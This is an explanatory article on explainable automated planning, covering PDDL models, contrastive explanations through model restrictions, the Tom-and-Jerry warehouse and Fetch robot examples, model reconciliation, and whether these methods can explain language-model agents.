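# Explainable planning and model reconciliation, and whether they can explain the actions of language-model agents

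## What does it take to explain a plan?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Planners, the programs that do this, are used in energy grids, warehouses, air traffic control, and search and rescue, among other areas listed in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025). Explainable planning, or XAIP, studies how to show people why a planner chose one action over another and what a puzzled user has misunderstood about the task.

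A plan often doesn't show the reasons for its actions. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes a planner for an electricity network that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The network doesn't need the change until the evening peak, but by then demand is too high to make it. An operator who sees only the afternoon step has good reason to ask why. The planner can generate an explanation because someone has written down a model of the network for it to use. It is much less clear whether the same methods can explain an agent whose plan consists only of sentences from a language model.

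### The planning model

A planner works from a planning model, a machine-readable description of the task. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, give a household example. At home there are a dictionary and a briefcase, and inside the briefcase is a paycheck. The dictionary and the briefcase should end up at the office, while the paycheck should stay at home. In slightly simplified form, and with a cost of one unit for each, the available actions are these:

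| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object in the briefcase | The object and the briefcase are in the same place | The object is in the briefcase | 1 |
| Take an object out | The object is in the briefcase | The object is no longer in the briefcase | 1 |
| Carry the briefcase to another place | The briefcase is at the place of departure | The briefcase and everything in it are at the new place and no longer at the old one | 1 |

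In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) write such a model as M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is the set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the dictionary is at home", and a state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. A is the set of actions, I is the starting state, G is the goal, and C is the function that assigns each action its cost. An action a can run in a state s only if all its preconditions hold there (pre(a) ⊆ s). Running it deletes some facts and adds others, so the next state is (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). In the briefcase problem, what the carrying action adds and deletes depends on what is inside the briefcase, which requires slightly richer notation. The goal usually specifies only some of the facts, and here it doesn't specify whether the dictionary arrives in the briefcase or beside it.

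A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action can run when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal, and optimal if no valid plan has a lower cost. Packing the dictionary and walking to the office is not a valid plan, because the paycheck goes too. Packing the dictionary, carrying everything to the office, carrying it home, taking out the paycheck and going back to the office is valid, with a cost of 5. Taking out the paycheck, packing the dictionary and walking to the office has a cost of 3. This plan is optimal because the dictionary can travel only inside the briefcase, the briefcase has to go to the office, and the paycheck stays at home only if it is taken out. Anyone who has the model can check that a plan is valid and optimal without knowing where it came from.

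Researchers usually write planning models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A committee under Drew McDermott of Yale drew up the first version for a planning competition in 1998, and ICAPS, the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling, calls it the standard language for planning models. A PDDL task consists of a domain, which lists the types of object and the actions, and a problem, which gives one starting state and goal. Ghallab and colleagues wanted the language to express the "physics" of a domain and to contain no "advice" about which action to use when. Fox and colleagues argue that this matters for explanation because whoever writes the model has to understand the domain but can ignore how the planner works, so users can follow the model too.

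### The model, the search and the choice

When someone looks at the three-step plan and asks "why take out the paycheck?", the question may be about the model, such as whether the paycheck is really in the briefcase and moves with it. It may be about the search, the process by which the program found this sequence among all the possible ones. Or it may be about the choice of this plan over the shorter one that skips the step. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) distinguishes similarly between the algorithm, the problem description and the plan, and sorts explanations by audience. An engineer debugging a planner wants to see the search, perhaps as a picture of the search tree, but the person affected by the plan rarely does.

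Fox and colleagues explain why a description of the search is a poor explanation. Many planners choose actions using a heuristic, which estimates the remaining distance to the goal from a simplified version of the task. An accurate account of the search would then be that the chosen action had the lowest estimate, which gives the user nothing to use or dispute. The everyday version, "because it got me closer to the goal", doesn't answer the question either. In their view, a person who asks for an explanation wants knowledge that the system has and the person lacks. In the briefcase example, that knowledge is the rule in the model that moving the briefcase also moves its contents.

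There is also a technical reason why most work in the field answers from the model. The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues notes that, given the model, one can evaluate a plan's properties independently of the method that produced it. Validity and optimality are relations between a plan and a model, so the explanation still holds if the planner is replaced by one with a completely different algorithm.

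An explanation drawn from the model can justify a plan, but it does not describe how the planner found it. The briefcase problem, for example, has two optimal plans, because the paycheck can come out before or after the dictionary goes in. If a user asks why the paycheck came out first, the model contains no reason, since the other order would have been just as good. The cause is whatever rule the search used to break the tie. Fox and colleagues accept this limitation because they think it is usually enough to show that the plan is no worse than the alternative, which is probably right for most users.

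Sreedharan and colleagues require such a justification to be sound, meaning that the stated reason must be the real one, so the decision changes if the reason turns out to be false. This requirement distinguishes a justification from a rationalisation. If a bank refuses a loan for lack of collateral and the applicant then produces collateral, the bank should reverse its refusal. A planning model makes soundness easy to test. If we delete from the starting state the fact that the paycheck is in the briefcase and run an optimal planner again, the new plan has two steps and no longer includes taking out the paycheck. The paycheck's presence in the briefcase was therefore the reason for that step.

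### What people expect from an explanation

A model of any size contains far more true statements than an explanation should include. To find out which ones belong, Tim Miller surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other (*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). Planning researchers have taken up three of his findings.

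Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative, which is called the foil. A question of the form "why A rather than B?" is a contrastive question. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods and labels one of them a spider. If a user asks why it is a spider rather than a beetle, the program can answer that it has eight legs and beetles have six. If the user then asks why it is not an octopus, the number of legs doesn't help, and the program has to reply that it classifies only arthropods. The label being explained is the same in both cases, but the right explanation depends on the foil. *Explainable AI* (2017), by Miller and colleagues, cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that contrastive questions are often easier to answer than plain ones, because the answer needs only the difference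 between two cases and not every cause of the event. For a planner, the foil is an action or a whole plan, and the planner can work out a hypothetical plan that fits the foil and compare its cost with that of the original.

Explanations are also selective. People pick one or two causes out of a possibly endless number, and their choices follow certain biases. The spider in Miller's example also differs from the beetle in its eyes and wings, but mentioning the legs is enough to explain why it is a spider. The plan with the briefcase also depends on the briefcase being at home before anyone can take it out of the house, but someone who asks about the paycheck doesn't want to hear that.

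Explanations are also social, because the explainer fits them to what the listener already believes. A housemate who watched the paycheck go into the briefcase will find the plan obvious, while one who thinks the paycheck is in a drawer will find the first step of the same plan bizarre. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a toddler who plays an optimal chess move. Everyone is astonished, and even a correct move like this needs an explanation when it clashes with what people expect.

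Miller's fourth finding is that explanations citing causes serve people better than those citing probabilities. The 2020 survey leaves this out, which matters little because the basic planning model has no probabilities. A more serious reservation is that this evidence concerns people explaining things to people. Miller extends it to machines using de Graaf and Malle's argument that people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect human-like explanations from them. That is plausible, but only studies with users of planners can show whether it holds for plans.

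Early systems were worst at the social side of explanation. Expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules supplied by specialists, at first justified a conclusion by showing the rules that had led to it. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) recounts how a second generation added the system's problem-solving strategy, and how researchers then sought "deep" explanations that would take account of what the user did and did not know. The idea of explaining to a particular person is therefore old, but much of the work on planners did not use it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) criticised planners for justifying their decisions in terms of their own model, on the assumption that this would help the human too, and called this a soliloquy. Such an explanation may be enough for an expert who knows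 how the planner works, but most people understand the task differently. The paper proposes model reconciliation, which means telling them about the differences that make the plan look wrong. The field's Explainable AI Planning workshop has since been renamed Human-Aware and Explainable Planning. It met under that name in Dublin in June 2026, and the programme of ICAPS's *HAXP* (2026) included a paper on large language models (LLMs) titled "Can LLMs Explain Plans Well?"

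### Agents whose plan is text

A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop with tools. Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* defines an agent as software that gets a task done by "planning its own steps" and using tools, for instance to open a file or change a line of code. The way the loop works shows that "planning" has a looser meaning here than in the sections above.

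*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model then generates a response. If the response contains a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the program runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool call. Anthropic describes the same loop for its own agents and notes that a complex task can involve dozens of chained tool calls. The log of messages, calls and results is the execution trace.

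Some of the text in that trace looks very much like a plan with its reasons. Codex has a built-in tool, update_plan, that lets the model write down a text plan and revise it as it goes. The tool has a required field for the plan and an optional one for an explanation, but none for preconditions, effects or costs. Many recent models also generate reasoning text, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) traces this text to further training on reasoning tasks, done after the usual training, in which the model generates intermediate text and then a separately marked answer. The paper argues against treating the intermediate text as a record of thinking. Codex also doesn't provide all of this text in readable form. According to Bolin, a reasoning item contains a plain-language summary and encrypted content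 that OpenAI's server can decrypt.

Language models can still plan well. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave them 360 new tasks modelled on the latest International Planning Competition. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the strongest conventional planner solved 234. But each task came with a standard description that provided a planning model, and a validation tool checked the solutions. Explanations based on such a model work regardless of how the plan was found, so Gemini's plans could be explained as well as any planner's. An agent repairing software or booking a trip usually gets no such description.

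Suppose a language-model agent is asked in plain English to do the briefcase errand and writes: take out the paycheck, pack the dictionary, leave for the office. The plan matches the planner's step for step. With a planning model, we can check whether the first step would still be there if the paycheck had been in a drawer by changing that one fact and solving the task again. All the other facts, actions and costs stay the same, and the new plan is optimal by the same standard as the old one. The agent's text plan has no such model behind it, so we can't check it this way.

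Given the altered story, the language model may well generate a sensible new plan, but nothing ensures that its other assumptions stayed fixed, or that the plan changed because of the story rather than chance in the sampling. Without written preconditions, effects and a goal, there is also no fixed standard for judging whether either plan is valid. It is not enough that the user finds the agent's reasons convincing. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that people can be satisfied with misleading explanations that match what they want to hear, and they imagine this happening with a system that uses GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to generate explanations.

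## How does a planner answer "why this action rather than that one?"

A planner can answer a contrastive question by solving the task again with the foil built in. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, worked this out for seven types of question. Their method has five steps:

1. The user asks a contrastive question, and its foil becomes a constraint, such as "Tom must load this pallet at some point".
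2. A program compiles the constraint into the planning model, which means rewriting the model so that only plans that respect the constraint can solve it.
3. The planner that made the original plan solves the restricted model. The solution is the hypothetical plan.
4. A separate program checks the hypothetical plan against the original model.
5. The user sees the two plans side by side, with their differences and costs, and can ask another question about either.

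For a planning model M and a constraint φ, every plan for the restricted model M × φ is also a plan for M and satisfies φ. A user's question can therefore only rule plans out. If c*(M) is the cost of an optimal plan for M, then c*(M × φ) ≥ c*(M). The difference is the extra cost of the user's alternative, provided that the planner finds an optimal plan both times. If the difference is zero, the two plans cost the same, like the two optimal plans in the briefcase example.

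### What people ask about plans

To find out which questions the method should handle, Krarup and colleagues recruited 15 people aged 21 to 39 with no background in planning. They read descriptions of three scenarios and watched an animation of a plan for each. In one, a family crosses a river under rules about who may sail the boat; in another, trucks and aeroplanes deliver six packages; in the third, a robot places objects on a grid. The participants wrote down their questions and rewatched each animation until they had no new ones.

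They produced 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, six "what" and five "how". Krarup and colleagues sorted 151 of them, or 89.9%, into seven contrastive types:

| Question | Count |
|---|---|
| Why is A in the plan, rather than not in it? | 75 |
| Why is A used at this point, rather than B? | 35 |
| Why is A not in the plan, rather than in it? | 17 |
| Why does A come before (or after) B, rather than the other way round? | 10 |
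| Why does A happen outside a certain time window, rather than only inside it? | 6 |
| Why does A happen at this time, rather than at least so much earlier or later? | 6 |
| Why does A not happen within a certain time window, rather than happening then? | 2 |

The other 17 were the "what" and "how" questions, plus six "why" questions that weren't about the plan, such as why a pink square in the animation had turned green.

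The 90% figure depends on a broad definition of "contrastive". A bare "why did the robot do that?" counts because it can be read as "rather than not doing it", which puts it in the largest group. Only 35 questions compared the planned action with a specific alternative. For two of the videos, the instructions also told participants to ask only about decisions and actions, which encourages "why" questions. That probably made little difference, since participants asked 65 "why" questions and only two others about the video without this instruction.

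The participants already knew the rules of each scenario, which probably matters more, because people seem to ask "why" once they know what is going on. Krarup and colleagues mention a study of people assessing an agent that played the video game StarCraft, in which over 70% of the questions were "what" questions, mostly about hidden information on the game's state.

### Two robots and six shelves

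The running example is a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. One pallet has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot can unload a pallet only at a shelf that a robot has set up. A robot cannot set up a shelf while carrying a pallet, and it cannot drive to a shelf that another robot occupies.

In the original plan, Tom drives ahead and sets up shelves 6 and 1, and Jerry carries both pallets. The plan takes 20.003 minutes, which is optimal. (The thousandths are tiny gaps that the planning language requires between certain actions.) Tom sets up shelf 1 at 8.001, more than ten minutes before Jerry unloads anything there. A user might think that Tom is rushing, and ask why this happens at 8.001 rather than at least eight minutes later. With that constraint, the planner finds the following plan:

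| Event | Original plan | Hypothetical plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tom starts to set up shelf 1 | 8.001 | 17.000 |
| Tom leaves shelf 1 | 9.001 | 18.000 |
| Jerry starts to load the second pallet at shelf 6 | 12.503 | 13.503 |
| Jerry leaves for shelf 1 | 14.503 | 22.001 |
| Jerry starts to unload at shelf 1 | 18.503 | 26.001 |
| The plan ends | 20.003 | 27.501 |

Tom has no other work and waits at shelf 1. Jerry has loaded the second pallet by 15.503 but can't leave because Tom is in the way. In this model, a shelf becomes free only when the departing robot arrives at the next one, so Jerry has to wait until 22.001. The delivery finishes 7.5 minutes late. The early set-up lets Tom get out of Jerry's way in time, but the user has to work this out by comparing the two plans.

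### Writing the question into the model

PDDL has no direct way to state that a plan must contain a certain action, so the compilation uses markers. Suppose the user asks why Tom never loads the second pallet, which is at shelf 6 when Tom passes. The program adds a new predicate (a template for facts) called has_done and makes it an extra effect of the loading action, without changing the action's preconditions. Then it adds the fact has_done(Tom, pallet 2, shelf 6) to the goal. Only the loading action can make this fact true, so every plan that reaches the new goal includes that action. In the resulting plan, Tom sets up both shelves, comes back for the pallet and delivers it. The plan takes 23.502 minutes, about three and a half more than the original.

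To forbid an action, the program adds a fact, not_done, to both the initial state and the goal. The forbidden action deletes this fact and no action restores it, so a plan that includes the action can't reach the goal.

The question about the early set-up needs both markers and a time limit. The program replaces the action of setting up a shelf with two versions and makes these additions:

| Part of the model | Addition |
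|---|---|
| Predicates | can_do, not_done, has_done |
| Set up a shelf, restricted version | Precondition: can_do. Effect: has_done becomes true |
| Set up a shelf, ordinary version | Effect: not_done becomes false |
| Starting state | not_done(Tom, shelf 1) |
| Timed facts | can_do(Tom, shelf 1) becomes true at 16.001 |
| Goal | not_done(Tom, shelf 1) and has_done(Tom, shelf 1) |

If Tom used the ordinary version at shelf 1, it would delete a fact the goal requires, so Tom has to use the restricted version there. The restricted version's precondition doesn't hold before 16.001. For every other combination of robot and shelf, the ordinary version works as before.

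The has_done goal prevents the planner from meeting the time limit by dropping the action, which it otherwise does when it can. In another example, Krarup and colleagues allowed Jerry to unload the second pallet at shelf 1 only between minutes 11 and 13, but didn't require Jerry to unload it. The new plan gave the job to Tom.

Once the planner has solved the restricted model, the program restores the original action names and passes the plan to VAL, a plan validator, which checks it against the original model. In *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019) include this check because they designed the framework as a wrapper around whatever planner and model the user already has. The compiled model is, strictly speaking, a different model from the user's. People who authorise expensive or dangerous plans, in oil-well drilling for example, may have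 verified their own model, and they won't accept an explanation that comes from another.

The check also catches real errors. To answer "why A at this point, rather than B?", the program runs the original plan up to that point instead of using markers, then applies B and has the planner continue from the resulting state. If another action is still in progress at that point, the new plan could violate a condition that has to hold until that action finishes. The restricted model doesn't include this condition, so only the validator can detect the violation.

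### The cost of planning again

For people to ask several questions in a row, the planner has to solve each restricted model quickly. Krarup and colleagues tested this on planning-competition problems about scheduling a space station's crew, stacking crates in depots, and operating lifts. They took four problems from each set and generated ten random questions of each type per problem, 840 in all. The planner, POPF, had three minutes for each question, or six on one hard depot problem.

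The planner found plans for 754 of the 840 questions. For each of the 12 problems, the median increase in planning time was under four seconds, but one question added 117 seconds. Another cut planning time by 245 seconds, probably because the constraint kept the planner out of an unproductive part of the search. These timings exclude the 86 questions for which it found no plan.

Thirty of those failures came from the 120 questions that remove an action from the plan, a failure rate of 25%, compared with 8% for the other types together. In the study of what people ask, this was by far the most common type of question. Most of the 30 failures came from two small crew-scheduling problems, where the planner found no plan for any of the 20 removal questions. The original plan for one of these problems had only 12 actions, and the goal may have been impossible to reach without some of those actions.

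A second experiment used up to 12 random questions in sequence, each restricting the model further, and gave the planner five minutes to find each new plan. On 20 of 30 problems, the planner still found a plan after all 12 questions. When it failed earlier, the cause was usually a single difficult constraint rather than the number of constraints.

### When the planner is not optimal

POPF doesn't guarantee optimal plans, so the inequality between the two costs may not hold for the plans the user sees. On the harder problems, many of the random questions led to a better plan than the original. In the most extreme case, replacing one action shortened a depot plan of about 256 time units by 85. Krarup and colleagues consider this an advantage of the method, since a sceptical user can improve the plan by questioning it. But in these cases the comparison only shows that the planner failed to find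 a better plan, so it doesn't justify the original action.

The opposite error is harder to notice: if the planner finds a poor hypothetical plan, the user's suggestion looks worse than it is. This happens even in the warehouse example. The constraint allowed Tom to set up shelf 1 from 16.001, but the planner scheduled it for 17.000. Jerry was ready by the earlier time, so moving up Tom's set-up and everything after it would have ended the plan about a minute sooner. About one of the 7.5 minutes therefore comes from the planner and not from the user's suggestion. The hypothetical plan also has Jerry set up shelf 3 at the start for no reason. "Your way takes longer" is a fact about the model only if the planner is optimal, because any other planner may have failed to find a better plan in the time it had.

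Sarwar, who extends the method to systems that combine discrete actions with continuous change, reduces this problem by repeating the search. After the program finds a hypothetical plan, it tightens the limit on the plan's duration and solves the model again. It then shows the user the best plan the planner found. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can't prove that no better plan exists.

Replacing an action at a fixed point is also biased against the user, because it keeps the beginning of the plan, which the planner chose to prepare for different actions. Someone who would have done things differently from the start sees their idea attached to a beginning that doesn't suit it. They can avoid this by combining two other questions, one that forces B into the plan and one that forbids A, so that the planner can rearrange the whole plan.

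### When no plan comes back

Suppose the user asks why Tom sets up shelf 6 rather than loading the pallet standing there. The program keeps the plan up to that moment, has Tom load the pallet, and runs the planner from there. No plan exists, because both robots are now carrying pallets and no shelf is ready. They can't unload without a shelf, and they can't set one up while carrying a pallet.

This result shows only that the suggestion fails at that particular moment. Tom can deliver the pallet after setting up the shelves, as in the plan that takes 23.502 minutes. The framework reports that it has found no plan, but not why. Krarup and colleagues add the explanation about the full hands themselves, and they leave the explanation of unsolvable problems to other work.

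In larger problems, when the planner finds no plan, the user often doesn't know whether it exhausted the possibilities or just ran out of time. None of the 86 failures in the experiment came with a proof that the problem was unsolvable. More time doesn't always settle the question, because planning with numbers and durations is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can decide for every such problem whether a plan exists. The same difficulty arises in systems with continuous change, for which Sarwar uses bounded reachability analysis. This technique checks whether any course of events up to a given limit leads to the goal, so a negative result rules out a plan within that limit.

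Even a proof is a poor explanation for most people. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) describes a more useful method, which simplifies the problem until a solution exists and then extracts landmarks, the conditions that every solution has to satisfy along the way. The explanation is a landmark that can't be reached in a less simplified version of the problem. In the warehouse, we could drop the rule that a robot carrying a pallet can't set up a shelf. Every solution then passes through a state in which shelf 1 is ready. No plan can reach that state once the rule is restored, so the user is told that shelf 1 can't be made ready.

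Another option, which Chakraborti and colleagues call an excuse, is to find a change to the problem that would make it solvable. Here, having shelf 1 ready from the start would be enough. Tom could then put down the pallet, go back and prepare shelf 6 for Jerry.

### The limits of a shared vocabulary

The method assumes that the user and the planner use the same names for actions, objects and kinds of fact. Without shared names, there is no constraint to compile. For example, if the user asks why nobody fetched a trolley and the planner's model has no trolleys, the planner can't construct the alternative plan.

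The method can't directly handle some questions, even when the model includes every object and action they mention. For example, a user might ask why the first pallet took so long to get from shelf 3 to shelf 6, but the model has no term for the time between two actions. Krarup and colleagues suggest using several constraints to push the two events gradually closer together, but the user has to work out which constraints to ask for. They also point out that repeated questions can in principle lead to any valid plan, since the user could replace one action after another until only that plan remained.

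Users of the framework ask a question by selecting one of the seven forms and filling in the actions and times, rather than typing it freely. Cashmore and colleagues say that turning ordinary language into these forms is a significant research challenge, because the same words may need different explanations in different contexts.

A user who shares the planner's vocabulary may still have different beliefs about the warehouse, such as that two robots can stop at the same shelf. The planner can answer without knowing this. But because a constraint can only remove plans, the user can't use one to try out a warehouse where robots do share shelves. They see a plan in which Jerry waits, and may or may not realise which rule they had wrong. They may also have different priorities. The planner compares plans by the model's standard, here duration, so the comparison won't persuade someone who mainly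 wants to save Tom's battery.

### Forced actions that serve no purpose

In an earlier version of the warehouse example, Cashmore and colleagues asked why Tom doesn't pick up the pallet at shelf 6 before leaving for shelf 1. In the hypothetical plan, Tom picks up the pallet, puts it straight back on the same shelf and carries on as before. This plan meets the constraint because it includes the action, but it doesn't help a user who wanted Tom to deliver the pallet. That user has to ask again and require Tom to unload at shelf 1.

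The marker in the goal requires the action to take place but not to contribute to anything, so the planner need not find a use for it. The easiest way to include an unhelpful action is often to perform it and then undo it. When Krarup and colleagues forced Tom to set up shelf 4, which nobody needs, Tom made a three-minute detour to do so and then returned to the original plan.

They tried to prevent this with a stronger compilation. It adds a second marker to every fact the forced action brings about, passes the marker on to the effects of any action that relies on a marked fact, and requires at least one original goal to carry the marker at the end. This ensures a causal chain from the forced action to a goal. The resulting plan took 29.003 minutes. Tom carried the first pallet to shelf 4, unloaded it there, picked it up again and took it to shelf 6. Setting up shelf 4 was now technically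 necessary, since Tom couldn't have unloaded there otherwise. But the plan still works if we delete the set-up, the unloading and the reloading together.

A plan is perfectly justified if no group of its actions can be deleted in this way. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) notes that deciding whether a plan has this property is NP-complete. No known algorithm does it quickly in every case, but faster methods catch many redundant actions. Cashmore and colleagues suggest looking for redundant actions after planning and, if the user's action is among them, ruling out alternatives and planning again. They suspect that no compilation can guarantee from the outset that the action will serve a purpose. Krarup and colleagues question whether users always want it to, because someone might force an extra action into a plan just to see whether there is room for it.

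### Do the comparisons help users?

Krarup and colleagues also tested the framework with 20 volunteers, among them students, engineers, software developers and a copywriter. The volunteers imagined they worked in the warehouse and questioned the 20-minute plan until they were satisfied or no longer found the questioning useful. Ten saw the full comparison, with the differences marked in colour and the costs highlighted. The other ten saw the hypothetical plan next to the original without these aids. Everyone then rated their satisfaction with the explanations on a five-point scale.

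| | Full comparison | Two plans without highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent | 24.2 minutes | 21.1 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Median rating | 4 ("somewhat agree") | 3 ("neutral") |

The difference in ratings was statistically significant (t = 5.57), but the p-value of about one in ten million overstates the certainty. With ten people in each group, the same t would give a p-value of about 0.00003, so the calculation seems to have counted every answer on the scale as a separate observation.

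The study's design is a more serious limitation. The study shows that people prefer a highlighted comparison to an unmarked one, but because both groups received hypothetical plans, it doesn't show that such plans are better than another kind of explanation, or than none. It also measured only how satisfied the participants felt, not whether they could predict what the planner would do if the task changed.

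In their comments, participants said they liked being able to compare plans but wanted more than a comparison. One expected an explanation to show "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided", and another wanted it written as a sentence. In the warehouse example, too, the user sees that Jerry sets off late but has to work out why. A hypothetical plan may also differ from the original in ways that have nothing to do with the question, as Cashmore and colleagues observe. Jerry's pointless work at shelf 3 is an example. Chakraborti and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to compute what all plans with the user's preferred property have in common. This can reveal conflicts between goals.

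*Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that looks for the cause of the difference directly. It removes details from the planning problem until the gap in quality between the original and the restricted version is as small as possible. In the warehouse, removing the rule that keeps robots out of occupied shelves would let Jerry drive to shelf 1 while Tom was still there and arrive at 18.503, after Tom had set it up. The late set-up would then cause no delay, so the rule accounts for the delay in the original problem. People seem to reason in a similar way. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026), participants explaining such gaps also left out details of the problem.

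## How does model reconciliation explain a plan that looks wrong?

A user who wrongly thinks that two warehouse robots can share a shelf may not discover the mistake from a hypothetical plan. In model reconciliation, the planner looks for the mistake and corrects it, using two models. The agent's model, M^R, produced the plan, and the human's model, M^H, is what the human believes M^R to be.

Chakraborti and colleagues defined the problem formally in 2017. Let c(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, or infinity if π doesn't reach the goal there. With c*(M) as before, a plan π needs explaining when

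c(π, M^R) = c*(M^R), but c(π, M^H) > c*(M^H).

The plan is optimal in the agent's model, but the human either sees a cheaper one or thinks that π can't work at all. An explanation is a set of edits, E, to the human's model that brings π closer to being optimal there. A complete explanation closes the gap entirely:

c(π, M^H + E) = c*(M^H + E).

To find the edits, a program breaks each model into single statements, such as "the block starts at location 1" or "moving requires a tucked arm". Each edit can only add a statement that is in the agent's model, M^R, or delete one that isn't. This prevents the planner from making its plan look better by inventing a blocked corridor, for example. The explanation can still be false, though, because it may include errors from M^R.

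A complete explanation answers "why this plan rather than any other?" because no plan in the corrected model has a lower cost. If the human names specific alternatives, the planner only has to show that none of them has a lower cost than π, which may take fewer corrections. Krarup and colleagues note that their method could count as a special case of model reconciliation, in which the user's question temporarily changes the agent's model.

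### A robot that has to crouch

The standard example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Its task is to take a block from location 1 to location 2. The two models agree about picking up the block and putting it down, but they differ on how the robot moves:

| Action | Agent's model | Human's model |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Requires neither |
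| Tuck | Tucks the arm and lowers the torso | Only tucks the arm |
| Crouch | Lowers the torso | Lowers the torso |

If every action costs 1, the robot's plan costs 4: pick up the block, tuck, move, put it down. The human expects the same plan without tucking, at a cost of 3, so the robot seems to waste a step. There are three differences between the models, and the human's view of the plan depends on which of them they hear about:

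| What the human learns | Cost of the robot's plan | Cost of the best plan the human can see |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | 4 | 4 |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and crouching | Can't run | 5 |
| Moving requires crouching; tucking also crouches | 4 | 4 |
| Moving requires a tucked arm; tucking also crouches | 4 | 4 |
| All three differences | 4 | 4 |

Telling the human only that the robot must tuck its arm before moving is enough to make the plan optimal in the human's model. But suppose the human later reads in the manual that the robot also has to crouch before moving. They still don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so they expect separate tuck and crouch actions, for a total of five actions. The robot's plan, which seemed wasteful at first and then sensible, now seems impossible to them, even though what they read is true.

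A monotonic explanation prevents this because it stays complete whatever further differences the human learns about. Chakraborti and colleagues give an example that makes two corrections to the human's model: the robot must crouch to move, and tucking its arm also makes it crouch. If the human later learns that the robot must also tuck its arm to move, the plan is still optimal in the human's model.

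By the same definition, the pair in the fifth row of the table is also monotonic and just as short, and it is arguably the better explanation. After hearing the published pair, the human could still think that a plain crouch would work instead of a tuck, since that plan also costs 4 in their corrected model. But a crouch would leave the robot's arm sticking out, and the other pair rules out this mistake. The definition doesn't distinguish between the pairs because it only counts corrections and compares costs, and it allows the robot's plan to tie with one that can't work.

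### Four kinds of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish four kinds of explanation by how much they tell the human:

| Explanation | Content | Complete? | Monotonic? | Corrections for Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference between the models | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Plan patch | Every difference in the actions that the plan uses | Not always | Not always | 3 |
| Minimally complete | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal | Yes | Not always | 1 |
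| Minimally monotonic | The fewest corrections that keep it optimal whatever else the human learns | Yes | Yes | 2 |

The model patch is easy to compute but can be very long. The plan patch is shorter, but it can include irrelevant details and still omit something the human needs to know. Suppose the human also believed that Fetch could throw the block to location 2. The robot's plan doesn't involve throwing, so the plan patch wouldn't mention it, and the human would still prefer to pick up the block and throw it. Showing that a surprising plan works is therefore not enough, because another mistake in the human's model may make a different plan look better.

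The two minimal kinds of explanation leave in place any false beliefs that don't affect the plan. Chakraborti and colleagues compare this to teaching Newtonian physics at school and relativity at university. This is sensible if the person will only ever see one plan. The monotonic version is safer for someone who works with the robot every day, because explanations of later plans will keep adding to what they know.

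### Searching through models

For the two patches, a program only has to compare the models. To find a minimally complete explanation, Chakraborti and colleagues use A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising option first. A planner would normally use it to search through states of the world, but here each point in the search is an entire planning model:

1. The search starts from M^H, with no corrections.
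2. It takes the model with the fewest corrections so far and computes the cost of an optimal plan in it.
3. If the agent's plan has that cost, the corrections made so far are the explanation.
4. If not, the search makes each permitted single edit and adds the resulting models to the queue.

The search tests each correction alone before testing any pairs, so the first complete explanation it finds is one of the shortest. To save time, it starts with corrections to actions in the agent's plan or in the plan the human expects. Correcting other actions would not change the cost of either plan, so the human's plan would still look better.

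The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts instead from M^R, where the plan is optimal, and puts the human's mistakes back in. It looks for the largest set of mistakes that can stay, in any combination, while the plan remains optimal. For Fetch, the human can be unaware that moving requires a tucked arm, or that it requires crouching, but not both. They must know that tucking crouches the robot. One mistake can therefore stay, and the explanation has to correct the other two. Once a set of mistakes makes the plan no longer optimal, the search can skip every larger set that contains it. Block-stacking problems with ten differences have 2^10 = 1,024 possible models, and with this rule the search expanded only 32 to 128 of them.

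A minimal explanation can leave out more in some tasks than in others. Chakraborti and colleagues created human models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from standard planning problems. With ten differences between the models, two or three corrections were enough for block stacking, and one or two for a planetary rover. In logistics problems with five differences, complete explanations needed four or five corrections.

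The search also slows down quickly, because each extra difference doubles the number of possible models, and the search must solve a planning problem optimally for each model it examines. For one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences, 109 with five, 600 with seven and 6,850 (almost two hours) with ten.

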